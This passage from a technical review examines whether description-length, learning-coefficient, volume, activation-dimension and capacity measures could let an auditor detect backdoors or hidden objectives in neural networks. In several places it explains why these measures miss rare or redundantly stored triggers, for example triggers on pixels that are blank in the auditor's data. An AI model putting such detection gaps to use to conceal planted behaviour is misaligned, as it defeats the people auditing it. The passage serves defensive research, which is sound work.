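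Epiplexity also differs slightly from task demand because it has no fixed performance standard. The best trade-off between its two terms depends on the amount of data to encode, as it did for the two spam rules.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can improve a model's score in two ways. It can elicit an ability that the model already has but does not show, or teach one that it lacks. Since the score beforehand may be equally poor in both cases, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate them by counting bits. For n training examples they define

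EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the code length of label y_i given input x_i, under the parameters just before training on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the trained model's average code length on fresh examples. The formula again gives the area above a final level, but this level comes from data the model has not seen. Excess description length estimates how much useful information about the task the model took in during fine-tuning. Despite its name, it does not measure how much information the model holds beyond the task.

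A network may memorise random labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, so the expected EDL is zero. Random labels gave a very high intrinsic dimension because that measure counts memorisation, which EDL excludes by design. EDL can be negative if a model trains for so long that it gets worse on fresh data.

Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to describe what we should expect to see when fine-tuning elicits an ability and when it teaches one. Suppose a pretrained model has eight candidate rules for a task and assigns them equal probability. Seven predict "not spam" for a certain email and one predicts "spam". If the label turns out to be "spam", encoding it takes log2 8 = 3 bits. That label rules out the other seven rules, so further examples add no bits. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, the total EDL should therefore be small, and the EDL per example should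 fall steadily as the dataset grows.

For teaching, they imagine a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from its first example. Before that, an example of the concept costs Δ more bits than afterwards. With n randomly drawn examples, the expected total is

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts at 2 bits each, the total approaches 200 bits. The EDL per example rises to a peak of about 0.6 bits at roughly 179 examples, then falls. It rises at first because an early example does little for the model's average performance while most of the other concepts are still missing.

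They report that Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models showed both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also found that an adapter became too small to match full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for eliciting, and above 1 bit for teaching. The reason for these thresholds is still an open question. First training a model in a skill such as multiplication turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and lowered the thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100.

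The pattern can be hard to interpret. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", the model learns the phrase almost at once, and the number of bits per example drops early even when the task is new to the model. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A hidden objective may need very few bits to install if it mostly redirects abilities the model already has, because installing it is then closer to eliciting abilities than to teaching them. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap on some tasks.

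### When an extra feature pays for itself

The two spam rules showed that the best model changes as the dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that neural networks behave in much the same way. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones. In their account, a network that trains on N examples ends up close to the model p that minimises

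L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the model's description length and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that it costs compared with the true probabilities. A complicated feature enters the model once N is large enough for its savings to cover its description.

To test this, they had a small network classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each image also had a colour related to the label and, in some experiments, a watermark, which was a pattern of black and white pixels down the right-hand edge. In the first scenario, the colour was easy to use but less reliable than the digit, and the theory predicted that networks would rely on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. In the second, because of random errors, the digit gave the right answer only 85 per cent of the time. The colour was useless alone, because its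 meaning differed between two groups of images, but the watermark showed which group an image came from. A network could therefore label every image correctly by memorising 50 watermarks for each group and combining them with the colour.

Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length separately. They shuffled everything else in the images, trained networks on increasing amounts of the shuffled data, and measured the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They used these estimates to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch features, then trained networks on the unshuffled images and recorded the size at which they switched. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. A larger set of watermarks delayed the switch, as the theory predicted. The networks switched more gradually than an ideal compressor would. The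 study used only small networks and features that the researchers could cleanly separate.

The watermark resembles a backdoor trigger because it has no natural meaning but changes how the network treats the rest of the image. If poisoned training data work in a similar way, a backdoor that takes few bits to describe could save more bits than it uses after very few examples. Suppose a spam filter is 98 per cent sure that a marked message is spam, but the attacker has labelled it "not spam". Encoding that label takes 5.6 bits. Two such labels take more than the ten bits assumed earlier for the whole backdoor, so an ideal compressor would already include the backdoor in its model. A real network might need many more examples to learn it.

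### What the regret theorem allows

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued informally in 2018 that the prequential code for the data must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the data and the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved a version of this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). Their regret R is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same training labels under the final network. Unlike EDL, R uses the training labels to measure the final network's loss, and the difference can be large. For example, a network that fully memorises 50,000 random labels for ten classes has a regret of about 166,000 bits and an EDL of about zero.

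They prove that, on average over training sets,

E[R] ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)]

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something drawn from a known distribution. θ is the final set of parameters, X the training inputs and Y their labels. The first two terms together are the description length of the parameters. The last term is never negative and measures how far the prequential predictions Q are from the true label probabilities P. If training involves no randomness beyond a fixed seed, the second term is zero. The expected regret is then at least H(θ | X), the number of bits needed to specify the final parameters to someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure but not the labels.

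The proof requires the trained network to give the actual training labels at least as high a probability as one could by inferring them from the final parameters. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when a network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. The condition fails if the network fits poorly or if its parameters almost reveal the labels. They say nobody can check it directly for a realistic network. That may matter less than it seems, because Bayes' rule limits any resulting shortfall in the inequality to the number of bits needed to encode the training labels using the final network, which is small when the fit is close. They also assume that regret is not negative.

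The description length in the theorem, H(θ | X), is a bigger limitation for an overseer because it measures only how much the parameters vary when the labels vary. Suppose the text of every email determines whether it is spam. Fixing the inputs then fixes the labels, and training with a fixed seed always produces the same parameters. H(θ | X) is therefore zero, even though the spam filter has learned a great deal and its regret may be thousands of bits. Likewise, a hidden behaviour that training produces every time adds nothing to H(θ | X).

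The theorem therefore justifies using average regret as an upper bound on how much the parameters depend on the labels, for networks that fit their data closely. It does not give the length of the shortest description of any particular network. A network with high regret may not hold much information. Low regret is also no evidence that a network lacks a hidden objective.

Yang and colleagues' experiments instead test whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was about 0.92. Among 99 trained on the harder CIFAR-100, three had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. All three fitted their training data very poorly.

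### How much the figures move

A dataset's prequential code length depends on the order of the training examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several. The order of information within each example can matter more, because it changes the prediction problem. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. With enough computing power, the board-first format had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, although both formats contain the same games. Models trained on the board-first format were also better at judging which side was ahead.

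The figure also depends on the learner. If the learning rate is too low, the loss stays high for longer and the area grows. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the requential code needed to reach a fixed loss became shorter as the parameter count grew by a factor of about 100, because larger networks learn more from each example. A larger network's code is shorter partly because the receiver does more computation to decode it. Even a rigorous method can therefore give quite different bit counts for a small and a large network on the same task at the same standard.

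Retraining after every label would be too slow, so researchers divide the data into blocks and encode each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. This can inflate the total number of bits. If the loss could have fallen from 1 bit to 0.2 bits per label during a block of 1,000 labels, encoding the whole block at the starting loss can add as many as 800 bits. Marty and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use blocks that grow during training, because the loss changes fastest at the start. Marty and colleagues train a new network for each block, while Yang and colleagues continue training the previous one. These are different learners and may give different totals.

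The figure also keeps growing with the amount of data. If a model's loss falls towards its final level as a power of the dataset size D, with exponent β, then by the formula Finzi and colleagues derive, epiplexity grows as D^(1−β) when computing power is unlimited. With β = 0.3, doubling the data raises epiplexity by about 62 per cent. The number of bits for "predicting English text" therefore depends on the quantity of text. Requential codes have a related fault, because they grow with every training step and never shrink, even if the network later forgets what it learned.

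The choice of method can change the estimate by more than any of these adjustments. In Finzi and colleagues' comparison, the area above the final loss was typically several times the requential estimate, although the two usually ranked similar datasets in the same order. Agreement on ranking is enough to tell whether text contains more structure than images, but not to detect the small difference a hidden objective might make.

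### Behaviour that the data never exercise

Even a perfectly stable measurement would miss some hidden behaviour. The code length of a dataset is the sum of −log2 p over its items, so if a clean filter and a backdoored one give the same probabilities for every unmarked email, the labels of those emails have the same code length under both. A prequential run on unmarked mail, like a random-subspace run, trains a new network and does not test the suspect filter.

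Adding a few triggered examples barely helps. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average by only π × Δ bits per example. If one email in 10,000 has the mark and the backdoor saves 5 bits on it, the average changes by 0.0005 bits. If the number of bits needed to encode each label has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 emails would be about 0.005 bits, ten times the effect. An overseer who has the poisoned training set could measure each label separately, and the attacker's labels might stand out because they take more bits to encode when the network first processes them. But this method searches data for poison, and it needs the examples that an attacker would withhold.

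If a two-part code described the suspect filter's own weights, L(M) would include the backdoor. Some measures do start from the trained weights. The learning coefficient, for example, indicates how far they can be compressed without much loss in performance. A requential code can use the suspect as the teacher, but it describes the student, which learns only from examples the teacher would plausibly generate. If a backdoored language model almost never generates its own trigger, the student will probably not learn the backdoor, and the code will be the right length for a clean model.

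## Measuring how much complexity a trained model uses

An auditor with a finished model can measure its weights and its activations (the numbers its units output as it processes an input). The weights show how precisely training had to set the parameters, and the activations show in how many directions the model's internal state varies across inputs. Unlike random-subspace runs and prequential codes, these measurements are made on the suspect model itself, so a planted behaviour could affect them.

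### Flat valleys and the learning coefficient

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which can lie between −1 and 1, and training has set it to the best value, 0. The number of bits needed to write the weight down depends on how far it can move before the loss rises noticeably. If the loss is w² and we accept a rise of up to c, then w can lie between −√c and √c, a range of width 2c^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near 0, and the range has width 2c^(1/4). The number of bits is log₂(2/width), where 2 is the width of the full range. The table uses c = 0.0001.

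| Loss | Acceptable width | Bits to specify w | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 6.6 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.002 | 10.0 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With many weights, the acceptable range becomes a region of parameter space with volume V(c). In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, the learning coefficient λ is the exponent in

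V(c) ~ c^λ

as c shrinks towards zero. Picking out the region takes −log2 V(c) bits, so each time the tolerance halves, the description needs about λ more bits. A flatter valley has a lower λ because its weights need less precision, and in this sense the network is simpler.

The second row of the table shows a limit of this measure. Making the valley a hundred times steeper adds more than three bits but leaves λ at 1/2, because λ depends only on how fast the volume shrinks, not on its initial size.

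If the loss is the sum of the squares of d weights, the acceptable region is a d-dimensional ball of radius √c. Its volume is proportional to c^(d/2), so λ = d/2. λ is also half the number of parameters in any regular model, meaning one in which no two parameter settings give the same predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Neural networks are not regular, because a signal passes through one layer after another and the weights multiply. Take two weights in sequence whose product should be zero, with loss (w₁w₂)². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the points of zero loss form a cross. The acceptable area is 4√c × (1 + ½ ln(1/c)). Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, this scales as c^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

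### From volume to code length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. They prove that a two-part code exists whose message for n data points exceeds the ideal length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The ideal is the length achievable by someone who knows the true probabilities. The whole number m describes the logarithmic factor in the volume (2 for the cross-shaped valley and 1 for a regular model). With n data points, a difference in average loss of less than about 1/n is too small to matter, so the sender can stop specifying the weights once their loss is within that tolerance. Setting c = 1/n in the volume law gives λ log n bits.

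The total message length is roughly n times the average loss plus λ log n, which is the same trade-off as with the two spam rules. The proof assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the true probabilities exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues also say that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning. This is a serious gap here because researchers have used fine-tuning to plant many of the hidden behaviours they study.

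### Estimating λ by sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can calculate the volume law for a large network directly. The usual estimate comes from disturbing the trained weights, w*, and recording how much the loss rises on average:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

The average is over weights w drawn at random with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

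The first term in the exponent makes weights with a high loss L(w) rare, and the second keeps the draws near w*. The experimenter sets their strengths with nβ and γ. The formula can be checked exactly with one weight and only the first term. If the loss is w², the average of nβw² is 1/2 for any value of nβ, and if the loss is w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is 1/4. These averages are the two exponents in the table.

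For a real network, the draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a procedure that starts at w* and takes ordinary training steps with random noise added to each. Urdshals and colleagues ran it on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. One estimate for the model with 6.9 billion parameters took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor.

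The method can be accurate for deep linear networks, which are simple enough that mathematicians can work out the true coefficient. No one knows the true coefficient of a language model, and there are good reasons to doubt the estimates. The theorems that guarantee correct sampling rely on conditions that neural networks do not always meet. The choice of β should not affect the estimates but does in practice, and the only setting with a theoretical justification is too unstable to use.

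The estimates of λ for the Pythia models are only in the hundreds, although the models have from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Even with a trillion data points, log2 n is about 40, so a λ of 300 would make the leading term of the description length 12,000 bits. That is 1.5 kilobytes, too little to hold a modest English vocabulary. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic, so they compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings, hoping that the errors affect every checkpoint alike.

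### Do simpler models compress better?

If λ measures complexity, a checkpoint with a higher λ should be harder to compress. To test this, Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight in a model to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, then compared it with the estimated λ. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear for each model, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

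The fits leave out some checkpoints, and a high R² is weaker evidence than usual here because both quantities rise during training, so each would also correlate with anything else that does. Plotting the rounding results against the training step gave curves of a similar shape. The experiment shows that estimated λ and resistance to rounding grow together in a given model, but not that comparing λ would reveal which of two models at the same stage of training is more complex.

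Other forms of compression agreed less closely. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave the expected trend, except late in the training of the largest model, where the curve flattened. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight mostly fitted the prediction, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave more complicated results. When the researchers removed attention heads, a type of component in transformers, the results were too erratic to compare with λ.

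The tolerance is also very loose for detecting a hidden behaviour. A rise of 0.5 in the usual loss means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next word-piece falls by about 40 per cent. Whether a model keeps a backdoor or loses it completely could affect the average loss far less than that.

### Measuring the volume itself

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the size of the region, not just the rate at which it shrinks. A trained network's local volume is the probability that random weights, drawn from the distribution used to initialize training, would land in the region around it where predictions stay nearly the same. "Nearly the same" usually means an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) on a chosen set of inputs.

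This probability can be converted into a description length in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an endless numbered list of random networks. The sender can describe the trained network by giving the number of the first one on the list that behaves almost identically. If the local volume is V, that number takes about −log2 V bits. No computer could search such a list for a real network, but the code is still valid. Unlike λ, its length depends on how steep the valley is.

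To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction from the trained weights and find the distance r at which the predictions have changed by the permitted amount. They repeat this for many directions and average r^n, where n is the number of parameters. Because r is raised to such a high power, the few directions with very large r account for almost all of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the search by favouring flat directions, in which the predictions change slowly. They identify these directions from records that a common optimiser keeps during training.

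The volume estimate can be far too low but is almost never far too high, because the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Converted to bits, the estimate is therefore an upper bound on the complexity a model uses. For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated volume is about one in 10^360,000,000, which is 1.2 billion bits. Listing the weights at 32 bits each would take just under a billion bits, so at this scale the method gives a looser bound than simply listing the weights. An upper bound cannot establish that a model holds more than its task demands, and the same limit applies to an auditor's compression of a suspect spam filter.

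Changes in the estimate may still be informative. The Pythia model's volume fell quickly at the start of training and then smoothly, as one would expect if the network was taking in information.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one in the usual way and the other, which they call "poisoned", to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The poisoned network generalised poorly but had no backdoor or trigger. At the end of training it had the smaller volume, so by this measure it was more complex. The difference appeared even when they measured the volume on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

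That is the most encouraging result here for an auditor, because a measurement on inputs where nothing looked wrong detected something training had added. But the poisoned network had the larger volume until about step 30,000, apparently because the extra objective slowed its learning, and an auditor who compared the two networks before then would have identified the wrong one as poisoned. The poisoned network also did worse on ordinary held-out images, so a standard accuracy test would have found the problem with less effort, though a backdoored network usually passes that test. Scherlis and Belrose write only that they hope such estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

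The two ways of measuring weight geometry also disagree with each other, so there is not yet an agreed value for a network's complexity, even to within a factor of ten thousand. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for the Pythia model, the volume changed roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would in a regular model. That implies an exponent of about 15 million for a family of models whose estimated λ is in the hundreds. They suggest one explanation is that their cutoff applies to any change in the predictions, whereas λ concerns only changes that raise the loss. Another is that the starting distribution limits how far the flat directions can extend.

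### Simple and short are different things

The essay *Simple versus Short* argues that a low λ does not mean that a network's algorithm has a short code. Its example is a computer program in which each symbol has a small probability, w, of being misread each time the machine reads it. If a single misreading spoils the answer, the output error grows in proportion to w. The loss grows as the square of that error, or w², so the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the error grows as w² and the loss as w⁴, so the symbol contributes only 1/4.

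A program that corrects its own errors can therefore be longer and still have a lower λ. Suppose one program has 10 symbols with no protection, another has 16 symbols that each tolerate one misreading, and the symbols' effects on the loss add up. The first has λ = 5 and the second λ = 4. The longer program counts as simpler because its symbols need less precision.

This is compatible with the theorem about two-part codes, because the code in that theorem gives the weights only as precisely as the predictions require and need not be the shortest program that could do the same job. But it makes λ harder to use as a measure of hidden content. If a network stores a planted behaviour redundantly, in several places that back each other up, the behaviour could add less to λ than a fragile version would. The essay gives "backup heads", transformer components that can take over when others fail, as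 a possible example of such error correction, but notes that nobody knows whether ordinary training favours it.

### Counting directions in the activations

The activation dimension is the number of independent directions in which a model's activations vary over a set of inputs. If a layer of a language model has 4,096 units, each input produces 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. A few thousand inputs produce a cloud of points in that 4,096-dimensional space, but the cloud may occupy far fewer dimensions. One TrojAI group expected backdoored networks to use more of their internal states, which also refers to activations rather than weights.

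A set of points has a local dimension and a global dimension. If the points lie on a circle, you can move along it only forwards or backwards, so the local dimension is 1. The circle extends in two perpendicular directions, so the global dimension is 2. Two of the three common estimators measure the local dimension, and the third measures the global one.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator takes each point and measures the distance T₁ to its nearest neighbour and T₂ to its second nearest. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d. If the points are spread evenly at random, the chance that T₂/T₁ is greater than x is therefore x^(−d), and the average of log(T₂/T₁) is 1/d. Turning this round gives

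estimated dimension = 1 / (average of log(T₂/T₁))

On a line, the median ratio between the two distances is 2. In 10 dimensions it is 1.07, and in 100 dimensions it is 1.007. The estimate for a high-dimensional cloud therefore depends on tiny differences between the two distances.

The maximum-likelihood estimator uses more neighbours. With k of them, the estimate at a point x is

[ (1/(k−1)) × Σ log(T_k/T_i) ]^(−1)

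where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours, and the experimenter then averages over all the points. The two-neighbour method is the case k = 2. Using more neighbours makes the result less erratic, but they have to come from a larger area, and both methods rely on the points having the same density throughout that area.

The participation ratio measures the global dimension. It starts from the variances v₁, v₂ and so on of the cloud along its main perpendicular directions, and equals

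(Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

If four directions have equal variance, the participation ratio is 4. Adding a fifth direction with a hundredth as much variance as each of the others raises it to only 4.02, whereas a count of all directions with nonzero variance would rise to 5. The participation ratio is therefore less sensitive to negligible variation, but it is also insensitive to anything that rarely moves the activations.

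### Tests on clouds of known dimension

Researchers can test these estimators on generated points whose true dimension they know. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) sampled points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, drawing 20 samples of 5,000 points for each dimension. The two-neighbour and maximum-likelihood methods both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove this error.

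The main cause is a shortage of points. Both methods need very close neighbours, but halving the typical distance between neighbours in 50 dimensions requires 2^50 (about a thousand trillion) times as many points.

Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimates cannot be used to compare the layers of a network, because they underestimate the dimension inconsistently across layers. The operations in nearly all networks can stretch distances only by a limited factor, at least for inputs of limited size, and no such operation can raise the true dimension of a set of points. The true dimension therefore never rises from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of standard image classifiers and of the language models Llama, Mistral and Pythia.

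A language model's possible prompts are finite strings of tokens, so its activations form a set of separate points, whose true dimension is zero in every layer. Schulte and Rügamer traced the rising estimates to changes in the distances between activations. In the early layers, the activations for different prompts move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. The ratios between those distances shrink towards 1, which raises the estimates. Across layers, the estimates closely follow an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer propose treating the estimates as a sign of that spread, which is close to what the participation ratio measures.

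The participation ratio has a bias of its own, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out. With P inputs and Q recorded units, they found that under certain conditions, roughly,

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

If the true dimension is 50 and the experimenter records 100 units on 200 inputs, the formula gives about 29. The estimate is too low because the usual calculation multiplies some activations by themselves, as if they came from separate samples. Chun and colleagues leave out those terms. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50 and some added noise, their corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

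They also applied the correction to a Llama model, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected participation ratio kept rising as they added sentences, while the corrected one hardly changed. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low in every layer but still showed roughly the right pattern across layers. An auditor who compares two models with the participation ratio should therefore apply the correction, or at least use the same number of inputs for both.

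Noise can instead make the estimates too high. When Chun and colleagues added random noise to points on a curved surface of known dimension, the two-neighbour method gave a figure well above the true one. The method uses very short distances, and at that scale the points seem to fill the whole space because noise moves each one a little in every available direction. A local version of Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratio did recover the true dimension, but it used two noisy recordings of the same inputs to separate the noise from the signal.

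The error can grow without limit even when there is no noise. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a coiled line with a dimension of 1. Each point has one neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so the ratio T₂/T₁ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. As the number of points grows, the estimate therefore grows towards infinity. The maximum-likelihood method also missed the correct value.

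Mordacq and colleagues recommend an estimator based on the shortest network of lines that joins all the points. For n points in d dimensions, the total length of this network grows as n^((d−1)/d), so measuring the exponent m gives d = 1/(1 − m). On the helix, the total length hardly changes as points are added, so m is about 0 and d is correctly 1. Among 33 pretrained image models, those with a lower estimated dimension tended to classify images more accurately, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The estimator can thus be useful for ranking models even if it is inexact, as it probably is at high dimensions. An m of 0.98 means 50 dimensions and an m of 0.99 means 100, so an error of 0.01 in m can double the estimate.

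In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) planned to report activation dimensions for small networks learning a simple geometric pattern. The dimension estimators failed a calibration test before the experiment, so Adly drew no conclusions from them.

### Why one correction will not do

An auditor can't correct the two-neighbour method's estimates by a fixed factor, because the method can err in either direction. Suppose it returns 20 for a layer of a suspect model. The true dimension might be 50, with too few inputs to show it, or it might be 5, with small irrelevant variations filling in the other directions.

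Choosing the right correction requires knowing how densely the inputs sample the cloud, how much noise there is and how regularly the points are spaced. An experimenter knows all of this for a synthetic ball or helix, but nobody knows it for a layer of a language model. The corrected participation ratio works because it corrects for one known source of error, the limited number of inputs and units. It measures a different kind of dimension, so it cannot be used to correct the local estimates.

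The errors also may not cancel when an auditor compares a suspect model with a clean one. Training a model to hide something could change how its activations are spaced, which can shift the estimate even if the true dimension stays the same. The auditor would see a real difference between the two models but could not conclude from it that one was more complex.

### Which function the complexity serves

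Even perfect estimates of complexity would not show what a network uses it for. Both λ and local volume reduce a whole network to one number, so they cannot distinguish a backdoor from the benign kinds of excess use. The poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume because it generalised badly, and an unpoisoned network that had overfitted its data would have a similarly small volume.

Both measures also depend on a set of inputs, because they record how the loss or the predictions change on those inputs. Scherlis and Belrose saw this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Some pixels near the edge were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them had no effect, and the acceptable region extended infinitely far in those directions. (Using the starting distribution to measure volume removes the infinity.) Such pixels would be a good place for an attacker to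 put a trigger. If a backdoor responds to a pixel that is always blank in the auditor's images, the weights attached to that pixel can take any value without changing the measured behaviour, so they add nothing to λ and don't make the network look more complex.

In practice, a backdoor may share weights with the ordinary task and so change the geometry somewhat, as the second objective did in the poisoned classifier. Experiments would be needed to find out how large the change is, and current estimators are far too imprecise to detect a small one.

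Activation dimension can also miss a rare trigger. For example, suppose a layer's activations vary equally in 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and a trigger shifts them by 10 units along a new direction. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the variance along that direction is about 0.01, and the participation ratio rises only from 50 to 50.02. If no input contains the trigger, the ratio stays at 50.

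More basically, activation dimension describes the signals that pass through a network, while the information the network has learned is in its weights. Two networks could have activations that vary in the same 50 directions, even if one applies a short rule to them and the other relies on a huge table of memorised cases. Their activation dimensions would be equal, but the second network would use far more complexity. Subtracting a task's demand in bits or parameters from an activation dimension therefore doesn't measure excess use.

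Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring local volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, to learn how hard they are for a model. That would link the complexity to a particular kind of task, but linking it to a backdoor would still require inputs that contain the trigger.

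## How much a model can hold

To work out how much of a model's capacity is unused, an auditor needs estimates of both the complexity the model uses and its total capacity. A network that stores each parameter in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information per parameter. Trained networks hold far less than this, so researchers estimate capacity by training networks to memorise as much as they can.

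### Filling a network with random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models of the GPT-2 design on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log2 2,048 = 704 bits. As with the randomly labelled digits, all a network can do with random tokens is memorise them. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of size V,

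stored bits = N × S × log2 V − code length of the data under the trained network

The first term is the length of the data without a model, so the difference is what the network saves.

The researchers then enlarged the dataset. The networks memorised small datasets completely, so the number of stored bits rose with dataset size before levelling off. The researchers took the highest total across all dataset sizes as their estimate of capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

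The plateau is only a lower limit on capacity, because training may miss weight settings that would store more. The plateau also depends on how often the network sees each item. Every run processed about 2 billion sequences, so each sequence in a dataset of 8 million came up only about 256 times. The researchers followed only one network's training closely. That network stored less in total from the two largest datasets than from the smaller ones, and the researchers expected longer training to close the gap.

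### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with facts written in ordinary English. They generated biographies of invented people and randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, which takes 16 bits to store, and a subject had 100, which takes 6.6. Together with a random pronoun, these details come to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no bits because the employer determined it.

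The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. The 2-bit result held for several transformer designs. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce it, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The rest of the training data mattered too. When seven-eighths of the tokens were useless text, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages raised this to half. The amount of one kind of information a network holds can therefore be a poor guide to its total capacity.

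### Why the estimates differ

Two studies from 2026 show how much estimates of bits per parameter can vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied a version of Morris and colleagues' method to two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example was a string of four random tokens with one random label, and only the label counted as stored information. The result was 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.766 to 0.825.

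Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reversed the design. They fixed the number of facts and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them without a mistake. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a randomly chosen object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". The smallest sufficient width, d, fitted the formula

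d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts, from 45 to 49,920. Width grew only with the logarithm of N, which looks like a far more efficient way to store facts than a fixed number of bits per parameter.

Most of that apparent efficiency comes from the formula leaving out the embedding table, which has a row of trainable numbers for every subject and relation. In the network that learned the largest dataset, this table held 99 per cent of the parameters, and the attention and feed-forward layers had only 4,617. The dataset contained about 700,000 bits, so counting only those layers gives about 150 bits per parameter, several times more than a parameter can physically hold. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets.

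| Study | Networks | What they had to store | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 1 to 8 layers | Random tokens | 1 million training steps | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs | Random facts in English | 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2 design | Random facts in English | 100 exposures | About 1 |
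| Basareh and colleagues | One layer, as narrow as possible | Random facts, one token per name | Up to 40,000 exposures, perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Two layers, very small | Random labels | Strong regularisation | 0.785 |

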